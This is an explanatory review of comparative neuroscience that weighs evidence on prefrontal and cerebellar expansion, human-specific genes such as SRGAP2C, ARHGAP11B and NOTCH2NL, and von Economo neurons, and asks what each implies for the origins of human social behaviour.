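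The human primary visual cortex is unusually small for the size of the brain, so almost any region looks large compared with it. Comparing the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex can instead hide its expansion, because association areas in the temporal and parietal lobes have also expanded. The comparison with the visual cortex shows that association cortex has outgrown sensory cortex, which few researchers now deny. It remains unsettled whether the prefrontal cortex has also outgrown other association cortex in humans alone.

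In *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, Barton and Montgomery (2019) argued that Donahue's team confused the prefrontal cortex's share of the brain with its allometric size, meaning its size relative to what scaling predicts. They considered the larger human share undisputed, but noted that overall brain size predicts prefrontal share even among other primates. Larger brains may need disproportionately more white matter and bigger cells just to keep distant regions communicating at the same speed. The prefrontal cortex could therefore take up more of the brain without gaining influence over the rest.

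Donahue and colleagues had already written that predictable growth and preferential prefrontal expansion can both be true, and that three species were too few for a proper trend line. The two teams therefore disagree less about the measurements than about what "disproportionate" should mean. Rather few people make up the two sides. Robert Barton is an author of three of the sceptical papers and Jeroen Smaers of two on the other side, and Smaers also reviewed Donahue's paper.

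The allometric dispute may matter less to the question of what humans can learn than its length suggests. A departure from the trend line would be evidence of something unusual in development, such as a genetic change that favoured the front of the brain. But an ape that followed the trend line to human size would still have about four times as much cortex to learn with. By the conservative border, humans have 4.5 times as much prefrontal grey matter as chimpanzees, whether or not a formula predicts it. Some of that volume may be the overhead that Barton and Montgomery describe, though probably not most of it.

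Miller and colleagues also cite studies in which absolute brain volume predicted primates' cognitive performance better than measures that correct for body size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys and gorillas rank in opposite orders on cognitive ability and on brain size relative to body size.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Using this method, Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2016) found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates (*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*). *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* gives 7.6% for humans and reports that the comparable frontal areas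 of the mouse also hold about 8%. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, so 8% is about 1.3 billion.

The number of prefrontal neurons also depends on where the border is drawn. Herculano-Houzel's group used the callosal border. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a count in which the frontal lobe holds 34% of cortical neurons and the prefrontal cortex holds 85% of those, or 29% of all cortical neurons (about 4.6 billion). That count includes the premotor and supplementary motor areas in the prefrontal cortex, though most anatomists would not.

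Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Gabi's team and Donahue's team both used the callosal border, yet Gabi's team put the human prefrontal region at 10% of cortical grey matter and 5.5% of white matter, while Donahue's team put it at 15% and 12%. Gabi's team cut up one hemisphere from a single brain of each species, whereas Donahue's team averaged measurements from 60 living people. A single brain could be unusual, but the twofold gap in white matter suggests that the teams also divided the tissue differently. This disagreement over data bears directly on whether human prefrontal connections expanded more than the trend predicts.

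Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues conclude that the human prefrontal cortex is distinctive for its absolute number of neurons, and they explain human cognition mainly by the very large number in the cortex as a whole. This fits well with the idea of a learning system that improves as it gains parts. The main difficulty with relying on neuron counts is that neurons differ from one another. Donahue and colleagues point out that prefrontal neurons in primates have larger and more branched dendrites, the fibres on which a neuron receives signals, than neurons in sensory areas. Neurons in the human prefrontal cortex are also more thinly spread, which leaves more room for connections. Two regions with the same number of neurons could therefore differ considerably in what they can learn.

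### The cerebellum as a rival location

The evidence for unusual growth may be stronger for the cerebellum than for the prefrontal cortex. In *Rapid evolution of the cerebellum in humans and other great apes*, Barton and Venditti (2014) estimated how fast the cerebellum and neocortex changed along each branch of the primate tree. Throughout ape evolution, including the human line, the cerebellum grew significantly faster than expected from the change in neocortex size. They suggest that this growth helped apes learn complex sequences of actions, and that technical intelligence was at least as important as social intelligence in human evolution.

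Miller and colleagues also found a relative increase in the cerebellum, but they placed it on the branch leading to all apes and detected no further shift in humans. A change that humans share with chimpanzees and gibbons can't by itself explain why only humans talk and teach as they do, although it may have helped make those abilities possible. The finding doesn't favour altered drives either, because Byrnes counts the cerebellum as part of the learning subsystem. If the crucial growth occurred there instead of in the cortex, the first hypothesis would remain largely intact.

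### What size could explain about social life

Some of the regions that take up a larger share of the brain in humans help people think about each other. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) compared the share of the brain that 21 regions take up in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Much of the frontal and temporal lobes took up a significantly larger share in humans, as did the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that is active when people work out what somebody else believes. The hippocampus, amygdala and basal ganglia took up larger shares in macaques. The back of the cerebellum took up a larger share in humans and chimpanzees than in macaques, which again suggests growth before the human line began.

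*Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* reports a similar pattern from scans of 29 chimpanzees and 30 humans. Parts of the frontal lobe are almost four times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and the right inferior parietal lobe is 3.7 times as large, but the strip that controls movement is only 1.3 times as large. Maps like these depend on matching each patch of human cortex to a patch of chimpanzee cortex, and Donahue and colleagues warn that some matches are uncertain.

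These comparisons do not show that selection enlarged the regions for social purposes. In the 2025 study, the chimpanzee shares were between those of macaques and humans, as expected if shares simply rise with brain size. The regions also serve attention, language and planning, any of which could have driven the growth.

The social brain hypothesis, which the psychologist Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s, is the best-known argument that social life drove the expansion of the cortex. He proposed that primates evolved large brains, and especially a large neocortex, because living in groups required them to keep track of allies and rivals. His main evidence was that primate species that live in larger groups tend to have more neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

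Later work has weakened the case. Miller and colleagues advise caution about such correlations and cite a 2017 paper by DeCasien and colleagues, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Powell (2018), in *The evolution of brain size and structure in primates*, found many competing hypotheses and no consensus. One reason is that results depend on how researchers measure brain size. According to *Why big brains?*, brain size relative to body size may partly reflect recent changes in the body. *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences* adds that brain and body size are so closely correlated (a median of 0.94 across studies) that correcting for one can bias conclusions about the other. In 87% of the cases it examined, the supposed cause of brain growth was correlated with brain size and body size in the same direction.

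Even if Dunbar is right about the cause, his hypothesis mostly concerns ability. More cortex could help a person remember hundreds of acquaintances, learn a language and the rules of a village, and follow what one neighbour thinks another knows. It could equally help with making tools or finding water, so a general gain in learning would improve these skills as well as social ones.

A person can understand other people well without wanting to help or please them, as with the sociopaths Byrnes mentions. A larger cortex might explain how someone predicts that a theft will ruin her reputation, but she also has to care about her reputation, or about something that depends on it. She might care because of drives she shares with chimpanzees, such as a liking for company or a fear of attack, which the larger cortex merely connects to more distant consequences. Measurements of cortical volume cannot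 distinguish that possibility from a new drive for approval.

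## Human-specific genes that act on the cortex

Measurements of the cortex show how much it grew in the human lineage, but not how that growth affected behaviour. Genes allow a more direct test, because researchers can put a human gene into an animal and see what changes. The human genome contains about 100 human-specific gene duplications (Song, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*). Roughly ten of the duplicated genes are active, occur in every human genome examined and have no common variant that would cut their protein short. The best-studied ones that affect the brain are SRGAP2C, ARHGAP11B and the NOTCH2NL family.

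### How part of a gene becomes a new gene

The coding parts of a gene, called exons, are scattered along the DNA, and the cell splices them together before it builds a protein. When eggs and sperm form, chromosomes sometimes line up wrongly and exchange unequal lengths of DNA, leaving one with an extra copy of some stretch. If the extra copy contains a whole gene, mutations in it do little harm because the original still works. If it contains only some of the exons, the cell may build a protein with a piece missing. Many of these partial copies probably do nothing, but a few interfere with the complete protein or acquire a new function through a later mutation.

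### SRGAP2C: more connections and slower synapses

All mammals have the gene SRGAP2. About 3.4 million years ago, a duplication copied the first 9 of its 22 exons. About 2.4 million years ago, a second duplication copied that copy, producing SRGAP2C (dates from *Complex intrachromosomal rearrangement in 1q leading to 1q32.2 microdeletion*). The complete SRGAP2 protein works on the receiving side of synapses, the connections between neurons, where it helps synapses mature and limits their number. The shortened protein made from SRGAP2C can pair with the complete one, which leads the cell to break the complete protein down. With less SRGAP2, synapses mature more slowly and there are more of them.

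Human synapses develop unusually slowly. Some in the prefrontal cortex are not fully developed until the mid-twenties, as Barker (2025) reports in *Protein tug-of-war controls pace of synaptic development, sets human brains apart*. When researchers transplanted human neurons without SRGAP2C and its sister copy SRGAP2B into the mouse cortex, the neurons branched unusually quickly. Pierre Vanderhaeghen, whose laboratory does these transplants, suggests that the delay gives experience more time to shape the cortex. He and his collaborators plan to test whether the delay improves cognition.

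In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used mice with the human gene SRGAP2C to find out where the additional synapses came from. They switched the gene on in a few neurons of the touch area, infected those neurons with a modified rabies virus that spreads backwards across one synapse, and counted the neurons it reached. Neurons with SRGAP2C received more input from other cortical neurons, both nearby and distant, but no more from below the cortex. In mice with the gene in all their cortical output neurons, brushing the whiskers raised the activity of 34% of the cells recorded, compared with 23% in ordinary mice.

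The team then trained 20 ordinary mice and 18 with SRGAP2C to tell two rough textures apart with their whiskers and lick a left or right spout for a reward. A mouse counted as a learner if it reached 75% correct within 50 daily sessions. In one cohort, 89% of the mice with SRGAP2C learned the task, compared with 63% of the ordinary mice; in a second, 91% and 58% did. The pooled difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.043), and different results from one or two animals could have made it non-significant. However, the difference was in the same direction in both cohorts, and the mice with SRGAP2C also completed an easier pre-training stage in fewer sessions.

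The two groups drank about the same amount of water, so greater thirst probably doesn't explain the result. The gene seems to have made the mice better at getting something they already wanted, which is what the hypothesis of a larger learning system with old drives predicts. But this experiment was unlikely to reveal a new drive. The genetic switch worked only in the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, which all belong to Byrnes's learning subsystem. Schmidt and colleagues also report no test of how the mice treated one another.

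Macaques are closer to humans, but the evidence from them is more limited. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, scanned four macaques with SRGAP2C and four without it from the age of three months to three years. The brains with the gene were smaller at three months and still growing at three years, when the others had already reached their peak size. Two-year-old macaques with the gene had more dendritic spines (the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses) on neurons in the touch area, but not on prefrontal neurons.

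The macaques with SRGAP2C also had less prefrontal white matter, whereas Donahue and colleagues found proportionally more of it in humans than in chimpanzees. The gene delays the insulation of nerve fibres, so the deficit might disappear later. Even so, these findings provide little evidence that SRGAP2C enlarged the prefrontal connections that people use to understand one another.

At the age of three or four, the macaques with the gene were slower than the others at picking food out of small holes, but at seven or eight they were faster and more successful. They also reached straight for food behind a transparent barrier less often, which suggests better self-control. Each group had only four animals. Meng's team also filmed the monkeys' daily habits and scored movement, rest, self-grooming, repetitive actions and sleep, but not interactions with other monkeys. People had raised both groups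 by hand from soon after birth, which would have made any social test hard to interpret.

### ARHGAP11B: more progenitor cells

Unlike SRGAP2C, which changes how neurons connect, ARHGAP11B changes how many neurons form. Cortical neurons descend from progenitor cells called radial glia, which line the fluid-filled spaces of the embryo's brain. Some of the radial glia's offspring, known as basal progenitors, move outwards and divide again before producing neurons. If each progenitor split into two progenitors one more time than usual, and the output per cell stayed the same, they would produce twice as many neurons.

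ARHGAP11B began about five million years ago as a partial copy of the gene ARHGAP11A. Later, a single DNA letter changed from C to G and created a new splice site, where the cell cuts the gene's RNA before joining the exons. This gave the protein an ending found only in humans. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification* reports that the gene increases basal progenitors only if it has this site, so the duplication alone would not have enlarged the cortex. The protein acts in the mitochondria and makes progenitors use more of the amino acid glutamine, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*. Neanderthals and Denisovans also had the gene, as *The Gliocentric Brain* notes, so it cannot explain how living people differ from them.

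In embryonic mice, ARHGAP11B produced more basal progenitors and sometimes folded the normally smooth cortex. But mice have very few basal radial glia, the kind of basal progenitor that probably did most to enlarge the human cortex. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) therefore tested the gene in ferrets, which have more of these cells. The gene greatly increased the number of basal radial glia and prolonged the period in which they made neurons. More neurons formed in the upper layers of the cortex, which provide many of the connections between cortical areas.

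Those experiments could have overstated the gene's normal effect by making cells produce too much of the protein. A later experiment in marmosets avoided this problem by using the gene's own control sequence to keep the protein at natural levels. The fetal marmosets still developed a larger and more folded cortex with more upper-layer neurons. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* summarises the marmoset work and extends the evidence to organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that ARHGAP11B helped the human cortex grow, but they do not show how much of the growth it caused.

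The evidence about behaviour comes from mice. In *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice*, Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues (2021) bred mice with natural levels of the ARHGAP11B protein and compared them with ordinary mice as adults. The mice with the protein had a larger cortex throughout life. They also had more flexible memory, adjusting better when something they had learned no longer held, and were less anxious. Wieland Huttner, who led the work, concluded in MPI-CBG's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* that expanding the neocortex improves cognitive performance. Neither the memory result nor the anxiety result concerns how the mice treated one another.

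The lower anxiety is more relevant to human social life than the better memory. Reduced fear of strangers may be one of the changes that let people live among so many of them, and it could easily be mistaken for a change in an innate drive. In these mice, however, the lower anxiety resulted from a gene known for enlarging the cortex. A larger cortex may have calmed the animals by restraining deeper circuits, or the gene may have acted on those circuits directly. If an ape and a human differ in fearfulness, their behaviour alone therefore cannot show which part of the brain changed. Standard anxiety tests for mice also mostly measure reluctance to enter open or brightly lit places, so they are weak evidence about how people feel among strangers.

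### NOTCH2NL: a delay before becoming neurons

The NOTCH2NL genes also increase the number of neurons, but through an older signalling system. When the protein Delta on a neighbouring cell binds to Notch, a cell-surface receptor, Notch sends a signal that keeps the cell a progenitor. Delta on the cell's own surface blocks Notch. Suzuki, Gacquer and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Expand Cortical Neurogenesis through Delta/Notch Regulation*, found that the NOTCH2NL protein, a fragment of a Notch receptor, interferes with this blocking. The signal stays strong, so the progenitor divides more often before its offspring become neurons.

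In embryonic mice, cells that received one of these genes, NOTCH2NLB, tended to remain progenitors. In cultured human cells, each progenitor given the gene produced more offspring and eventually more neurons. In *Human-specific NOTCH2NL genes affect Notch signaling and cortical neurogenesis*, Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues (2018) also tested progenitors without NOTCH2NL and found that they became neurons sooner. Removing a gene shows what it normally does, while adding one can produce effects that the gene never has in its normal setting.

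Other apes have similar fragments, but only the human ones appear to make a stable protein. Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, confirmed that the ape copies lack a four-letter DNA deletion needed to make the protein, and estimated that the protein-coding copies appeared 2.2 to 3.7 million years ago. All 69 sets of human chromosomes they examined had NOTCH2NLA, but in 23 of them a natural copying process had overwritten NOTCH2NLB with the sequence of NOTCH2NLA. If chromosomes with and without NOTCH2NLB pair at random, about one person in nine has no NOTCH2NLB. No universal human trait can therefore depend on NOTCH2NLB in particular, though people without it may lose nothing, because they have extra NOTCH2NLA, whose protein is almost the same.

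Embryonic tissue and cultured cells have no social behaviour to test, so the closest evidence comes from people who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 where these genes lie or have an extra copy of it. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports an unusually small head in 72% of people with the deletion and an unusually large one in 42% of those with the duplication. Both are also linked to autism and schizophrenia, which often affect social life.

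These cases fit the idea that NOTCH2NL affects brain size, but they do not isolate its effect because the same stretch of DNA contains other genes. One of these is NBPF14, which works with NOTCH2NLB on progenitors, according to *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*. Extra copies do not make people more sociable. Both too few and too many copies can cause problems, which would be expected if development had adapted to a particular number.

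### What selection scans can show

New genes are only a small part of what changed. The protein-coding DNA of humans and chimpanzees is 99% identical, and Song and colleagues cite vertebrate studies suggesting that more than 80% of adaptive changes are in DNA that controls when and where genes are active. To find such changes, researchers look for stretches of DNA that changed quickly in humans but hardly differ among other species, which suggests that they do something important. Geneticists call these stretches human accelerated regions, or HARs. For example, the mouse, macaque and chimpanzee might share the same 200 letters, while humans differ at ten of them.

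Early searches found 3,171 human accelerated regions (HARs). A later comparison of humans with 240 other mammals found 312, and another that used many new primate genomes found 1,674. The totals differ because each team chose its own species and thresholds for how little a region must vary among other animals and how quickly it must have changed in humans. HARs tend to lie near genes involved in the development of the nervous system, so natural selection probably altered human brains through some of them. They also tend to lie near DNA that affects the skeletal proportions needed for walking upright, so we can't infer that a region affects social life just because it is a HAR.

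A scan can indicate that selection acted on a region, but not what the region does. Song and colleagues list four obstacles to finding out. The region may control a gene far away on the chromosome. It may act only in one type of cell at one stage of development. Its effect may be too small to measure. It may do nothing in a mouse, because the gene it controls has a different role there.

Researchers have overcome these obstacles in only a handful of cases. The best known is HARE5, a region whose human version makes a nearby gene, FZD8, more active in progenitors, so that they can produce more neurons. In a larger screen, researchers deleted 409 HARs one at a time, and 15 of the deletions changed how fast neural stem cells multiplied. The other 394 HARs may have no function, or a function that a test of cell division cannot detect.

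The closest genetic link to social behaviour is again through autism. Song and colleagues cite evidence that rare mutations in HARs contribute to autism more clearly than mutations in conserved brain enhancers (stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity). This shows that HARs matter for brain development in people today, but not that the changes that made them HARs created human social abilities. A mutation can damage a region whether or not its recent changes were related to social life.

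### Where researchers have looked

The list of human-specific brain genes is weighted towards the cortex partly because of where researchers search. Suzuki's team measured gene activity in human fetal cortex between 7 and 21 weeks of gestation and found 35 protein-coding gene duplicates potentially unique to humans and their closest relatives. The team took no samples from the hypothalamus or brainstem, so it could not have found a duplicate that was active only there. Even within the cortex, the search missed ARHGAP11B because its activity fell below the threshold. A gene's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it does nothing.

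Studies of gene regulation often have the same limitation. Caglayan, Ayhan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular features driving cellular complexity of human brain evolution*, found that 30% of known HARs overlap control regions active in the posterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the hemisphere that takes part in thinking about other minds. That is two and a half times the overlap expected by chance, but without matching samples from the hypothalamus, nobody can tell whether the overlap is greater in the cortex. The same team found that several human cortical areas have unusually many of the immature cells that later insulate nerve fibres. Because they also checked part of the striatum and part of the hippocampus and found no such difference, this is reasonable evidence that the change affected the cortex more.

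Searching the cortex makes sense if the aim is to explain its large size, especially since fetal brain tissue is scarce. But the results are not evidence that little changed elsewhere in the brain. Gene activity in the cerebellum, for example, changed a great deal.

All three genes could act below the cortex too. Barker describes work by Franck Polleux's group in which SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C slowed the maturation of microglia, immune cells that live throughout the brain. Radial glia build the rest of the brain as well as the cortex, so ARHGAP11B might affect other regions. NOTCH2NL might too, because many animal tissues use Notch signals, but direct evidence is hard to get. According to Real and colleagues, large catalogues of gene activity such as GTEx contain almost nothing on these genes, because the usual sequencing methods read DNA in pieces too short to tell near-identical copies apart.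 Meng's macaques could provide evidence on SRGAP2C, since the control sequence they carry is active in neurons generally, but the team examined almost only cortical tissue.

### From a cortical gene to human social life

These genes are specific to humans and affect the cortex. To support a cortical explanation of human social life, they must also change social behaviour, and the change must be large enough to account for the difference between humans and other species without altered drives.

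The human origin of these genes is well established. So is their effect on the cortex, at least for ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, where evidence from several species or from human tissue agrees. Selection probably favoured the genes, but nobody knows whether the benefit was social or practical. Dating the genes doesn't settle this, because there are no fossils to show when teaching or concern for reputation began.

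The evidence about behaviour is much weaker. SRGAP2C helped mice learn about textures and may have helped a few macaques use their hands, and ARHGAP11B made mice more flexible and calmer. None of these experiments tested whether the animals became more tolerant of strangers, more attentive to others or better at learning from them. Among the human-specific changes that Song and colleagues discuss, the ones shown to affect communication are in FOXP2 and NOVA1, which alter mouse calls.

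Defenders of the cortical explanation can reply that better general learning should improve social skills too. But in that case the genes are not specifically social and, as with cortical size, they don't explain why a better learner would care what others think.

Schmidt's mice would allow a fairer comparison. In that line, SRGAP2C stays off until an enzyme removes a block in the DNA, and breeders can choose where in the brain the enzyme appears. They could breed one group with the gene active only in the cortex and another with it active only in the hypothalamus, then give both groups the same choice between a familiar mouse, a stranger and an empty chamber. If only the cortical group behaved differently, that would be the first direct evidence that one of these genes affects social behaviour through the cortex.

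## Von Economo neurons and the claim that they serve social life

Some researchers have looked for the source of human social abilities in one kind of cortical neuron rather than in the size of the cortex. The von Economo neuron (VEN) is a large, thin cell that clusters in two regions of the human brain. At first, anatomists found it in no other primates except the great apes. They later reported it in whales and elephants, which also have large brains and complex social lives. VENs became known as the cells that make us human. They may send signals from the cortex to the brainstem, which would make them a direct link from Byrnes's learning subsystem to his steering subsystem.

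### What counts as a von Economo neuron

The neurologist Constantin von Economo described these cells in the 1920s, after mistaking them for a sign of disease. *Von Economo Neurons* (Banovac, Sedmak and colleagues, 2021) reports that he found them only in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemisphere, and the frontoinsular cortex, at the front of the insula, an area of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. In both places he found them only in layer 5b, the lower part of the fifth of the cortex's six layers.

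Most neurons that send signals out of the cortex are pyramidal cells. A pyramidal cell has a roughly triangular body, one thick dendrite that rises towards the brain's surface, and several thin dendrites at its base. A VEN has a stick-like body, 50 to 120 micrometres long and 5 to 10 wide, and a single thick dendrite at its base that ends in a brush of fine branches. Its axon starts near the end of that dendrite, at least 100 micrometres from the nucleus, whereas a pyramidal cell's axon usually starts at the cell body. Fork cells, which are found alongside VENs, also have one thick dendrite at the base, but their upper dendrite splits in two.

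Ordinary spindle-shaped neurons are easy to mistake for VENs. They occur throughout the cortex, especially in layer 6, and some pyramidal cells in layers 3 and 5 have a similar shape. The axons of these ordinary cells start at the cell body or within about 10 micrometres of it. Most searches for VENs have used the Nissl stain, which colours only the cell body and the beginnings of the dendrites, so it misses the features that best distinguish these cells from VENs. The Golgi stain shows whole cells, but Banovac and colleagues knew of only three Golgi studies that showed where a VEN's axon begins.

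Von Economo also required a special cell to be abundant in particular regions and layers. Many recent studies drop this requirement and count any large spindle-shaped neuron as a VEN. Results can conflict even in humans. One team found no VENs in area 10, at the very front of the brain, in eight people, while another found them there in all five people it examined. Fuentealba-Villarroel, Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Spindle-Shaped Neurons in the Human Posteromedial (Precuneus) Cortex*, found spindle-shaped neurons near the back of the brain, far from the two classic regions. Some had an axon that emerged from the cell body, and the team sensibly called the cells only possible VENs.

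### The species list

The argument that VENs serve social life has three premises. Species with large brains and complex societies have VENs, the neurons lie in cortex that becomes active in social situations, and a dementia that destroys them early also destroys empathy. Allman, Tetreault and colleagues combined these premises in their 2011 paper, *The von Economo neurons in the frontoinsular and anterior cingulate cortex*.

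The early evidence fitted the first premise well. A 1999 survey of the anterior cingulate cortex in 28 primate species found VENs only in humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. They were rare in orangutans, which spend much of their time alone.

But the survey had not covered the insula. Evrard, Forro and Logothetis (2012), in *Von Economo Neurons in the Anterior Insula of the Macaque Monkey*, reported VENs there in macaques. Evrard's later review, *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex* (2019), puts VENs at about 3% of the layer 5 neurons in that part of the macaque brain and fork cells at about 1%. He adds gibbons, cows, sheep, deer, horses, pigs and the rock hyrax, a small relative of the elephant, to the list. He concludes that an animal needs neither a large brain nor a complex society to have VENs.

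| Animals | Where researchers report VENs | Axon starting far from the cell body |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Frontoinsular and anterior cingulate cortex; disputed elsewhere | Shown |
| Great apes | Frontoinsular and anterior cingulate cortex | Not shown |
| Macaques | Anterior insula; a few in anterior cingulate cortex | Shown |
| Elephants | Frontoinsular and anterior cingulate cortex | Not shown |
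| Whales and dolphins | Anterior insula, anterior cingulate cortex and frontal pole; throughout the cortex in the bowhead whale | Not shown |
| Sheep, cows and deer | Several areas, from the front of the cortex to the back | Not shown |
| Pygmy hippopotamus | Throughout the cortex, including visual and motor areas | Not shown |

If any large spindle-shaped neuron counts as a VEN, the link with social life is weak. Pygmy hippopotamuses live mostly alone, yet they have such cells in every cortical area researchers have examined. In the bowhead whale, Mary Ann Raghanti and her colleagues found high numbers of them in all regions of the cortex, with the most at the crests of the cortical folds. A cell that is just as common in visual or motor cortex probably has no specifically social function.

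Under the strict definition, only humans and macaques certainly qualify, because nobody has shown the distant axon in the other species. Great apes would probably qualify too, since their cells look very like human ones and lie in the same places. Whales and elephants mattered to the argument because they seemed to have evolved the same cell independently under similar social pressures. Without them, the evidence for the premise comes only from these primates, which may all have inherited VENs from one common ancestor.

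Allman and colleagues also offered an explanation based on brain size, after finding VENs only in primates whose brains weigh more than about 300 grams. Signals have further to travel in a large brain, and there is no room to thicken every axon to speed them up. A few large cells could therefore send the gist of a message quickly while their neighbours send the details more slowly. Allman and colleagues thought this would be particularly useful in fast-moving social encounters, though not only there. The macaque, whose brain weighs about 100 grams or less, is a problem for the size threshold as well as for the social account. VENs could still be fast relays, but testing this requires measuring how thick their axons are and how fast they conduct.

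### Counts in humans and apes

Even if VENs serve social life, they can help explain what is new in humans only if they changed on the human line. The most obvious candidate for such a change is their number. Allman and colleagues found more VENs in humans than in great apes in both the frontoinsular and anterior cingulate cortex. They also counted every VEN in single sections through the frontoinsular cortex, and found 2,415 in a human, 919 in a gorilla and 354 in a chimpanzee.

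However, VENs made up a smaller percentage of the neurons in humans than in apes, again in both regions. The human cortex is so much larger than an ape's that more VENs would be expected, and the lower percentage means that other neurons increased proportionally more. As with the prefrontal cortex, the answer depends on whether absolute numbers or percentages matter more. Absolute numbers may matter more if VENs act on distant targets, because the effect there depends on how many axons arrive.

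The plotted sections show the difference only roughly, because each came from one individual and the human was a toddler. The gorilla also had more VENs than the other apes, and its count in the anterior cingulate cortex approached the lower end of the human range. It had grown up in what Allman and colleagues call an exceptionally enriched environment. They found no VENs in human fetuses before the 36th week after conception, and most appeared in the months after birth, so experience could conceivably affect how many develop. One gorilla cannot establish this, but its count is a reason to be careful about attributing the whole difference between humans and apes to genes.

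One other sign of a human change is in the proteins that VENs contain. Cauda, Geminiani and Vercelli (2014), in *Evolutionary appearance of von Economo's neurons in the mammalian cerebral cortex*, cite a comparison in which a larger share of human VENs than of ape VENs contained three proteins. No other type of neuron in the same layer differed as much between the species. But the three proteins are best known for roles in digestion and immunity, and their role in VENs is unclear.

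### Social activity and dementia

The second premise concerns where the neurons are found. Brain scans show activity in the frontoinsular and anterior cingulate cortex when people feel guilt or embarrassment, deceive someone, or discover that a partner in a game has not returned their cooperation. In mothers, the frontoinsular cortex also responds to the cries of distressed infants. Allman and colleagues describe many of these situations as social errors, in which something has gone wrong between people and needs a quick response.

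The same regions also respond to non-social events, such as tasting something disgusting, losing a gamble, solving an anagram by sudden insight or recognising an object emerging from visual noise. Evrard describes the insula as cortex that first receives signals about the state of the body, such as temperature, pain and the condition of the gut, and then combines them with other information. The front of the insula helps to regulate the heart and other organs. Embarrassment and guilt may activate it because they affect the body, as losing a bet does.

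The scans also provide little evidence about VENs in particular, because VENs make up only about 3% of the layer 5 neurons in the human anterior cingulate cortex, according to Fuentealba-Villarroel and colleagues, and a scanner measures the combined activity of far larger blocks of tissue. The anterior insula as a whole may be a better candidate for a human change than VENs are. Evrard cites a comparison of 30 primate species in which the anterior insula grew more in humans than the rest of the cortex did.

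Frontotemporal dementia provides the best evidence for a social role. In its behavioural variant, people lose empathy, social awareness and self-control, often while their memory is still fairly good. Allman and colleagues report that these patients had on average 74% fewer VENs in the anterior cingulate cortex than healthy people, and that many of the remaining VENs were badly misshapen. Cauda and colleagues report a 69% loss. Both figures come from work by the neurologist William Seeley, which Allman co-authored. Cauda and colleagues also cite evidence that patients who had lost more VENs in the right frontoinsular cortex had worse symptoms.

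Seeley's group found no significant loss of VENs in Alzheimer's disease, which usually damages memory before social behaviour. This suggests that the loss is not just a general effect of dementia. An earlier study reported a 60% loss in late Alzheimer's disease, but it used a less reliable counting method and may have examined patients at a more advanced stage.

Findings in other disorders are less consistent. People born without all or part of the corpus callosum often misread social cues. One person with a partial absence had 50% fewer VENs, and one with a complete absence had 90% fewer. In autism, one study found no difference in VENs in the frontoinsular cortex, and another found more VENs relative to pyramidal cells. A third, in the anterior cingulate cortex, found unusually high numbers in three of nine people and unusually low numbers in the other six. These samples are too small to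 show whether autism affects VENs.

The dementia also kills fork cells early, and as it advances it shrinks large parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. Besides its social symptoms, it commonly makes patients overeat or crave sweet food, which would fit a role for these regions in regulating the body. To attribute the loss of empathy to VENs, researchers would have to show that the disease spares the other cells that send signals out of the same cortex.

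### A cell type shared with mice

Gene activity suggests that VENs belong to a wider class of cells, which the disease may attack as a whole. In *Transcriptomic evidence that von Economo neurons are regionally specialized extratelencephalic-projecting excitatory neurons*, Hodge, Miller and colleagues (2020) sorted 561 cell nuclei into 22 groups by gene activity. The nuclei came from layer 5 of the frontoinsular cortex of two men who had died of heart disease. In one group of 23 nuclei, the genes that earlier work had linked to VENs were active.

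The nuclei had been separated from their cells, so Hodge's team did not know the cells' shapes. To estimate the proportions of each shape, they stained brain tissue from five other donors for two genes typical of the group. About 25% of the stained cells were VENs, about 60% were pyramidal cells, and a few of the rest were fork cells. The team found no difference in gene activity that separated the three shapes. But if the same proportions held for the 23 nuclei, only about six came from VENs, too few to reveal subtle differences.

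Hodge and colleagues then compared all the excitatory neurons in their sample with those from another part of the human cortex and two areas of the mouse cortex. The group that contained the VENs matched the mouse's extratelencephalic neurons, whose axons researchers had already traced to the brainstem and other deep targets. The team inferred that human VENs probably send their axons to similar places, but they did not trace those axons.

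Mice have no VENs, but their extratelencephalic neurons have the same general identity in a different shape. A VEN therefore looks like a variant of an old mammalian cell type rather than a new one. The same type also occurs in the human temporal lobe, where it is rarer and expresses several different genes.

This weakens the dementia argument considerably. If the disease attacks extratelencephalic neurons in general, VENs may just be the ones whose loss is easiest to see under a microscope. Hodge and colleagues point out that mice with genetic versions of the dementia develop behavioural problems like those of patients, even though mice have no VENs. Similar symptoms can therefore arise without VENs, though this does not prove that VENs are unimportant in people. Researchers could settle the matter by counting the pyramidal cells in patients' brains that have the same gene activity as VENs.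 If most of those cells survived while the VENs died, the dementia argument would be much stronger.

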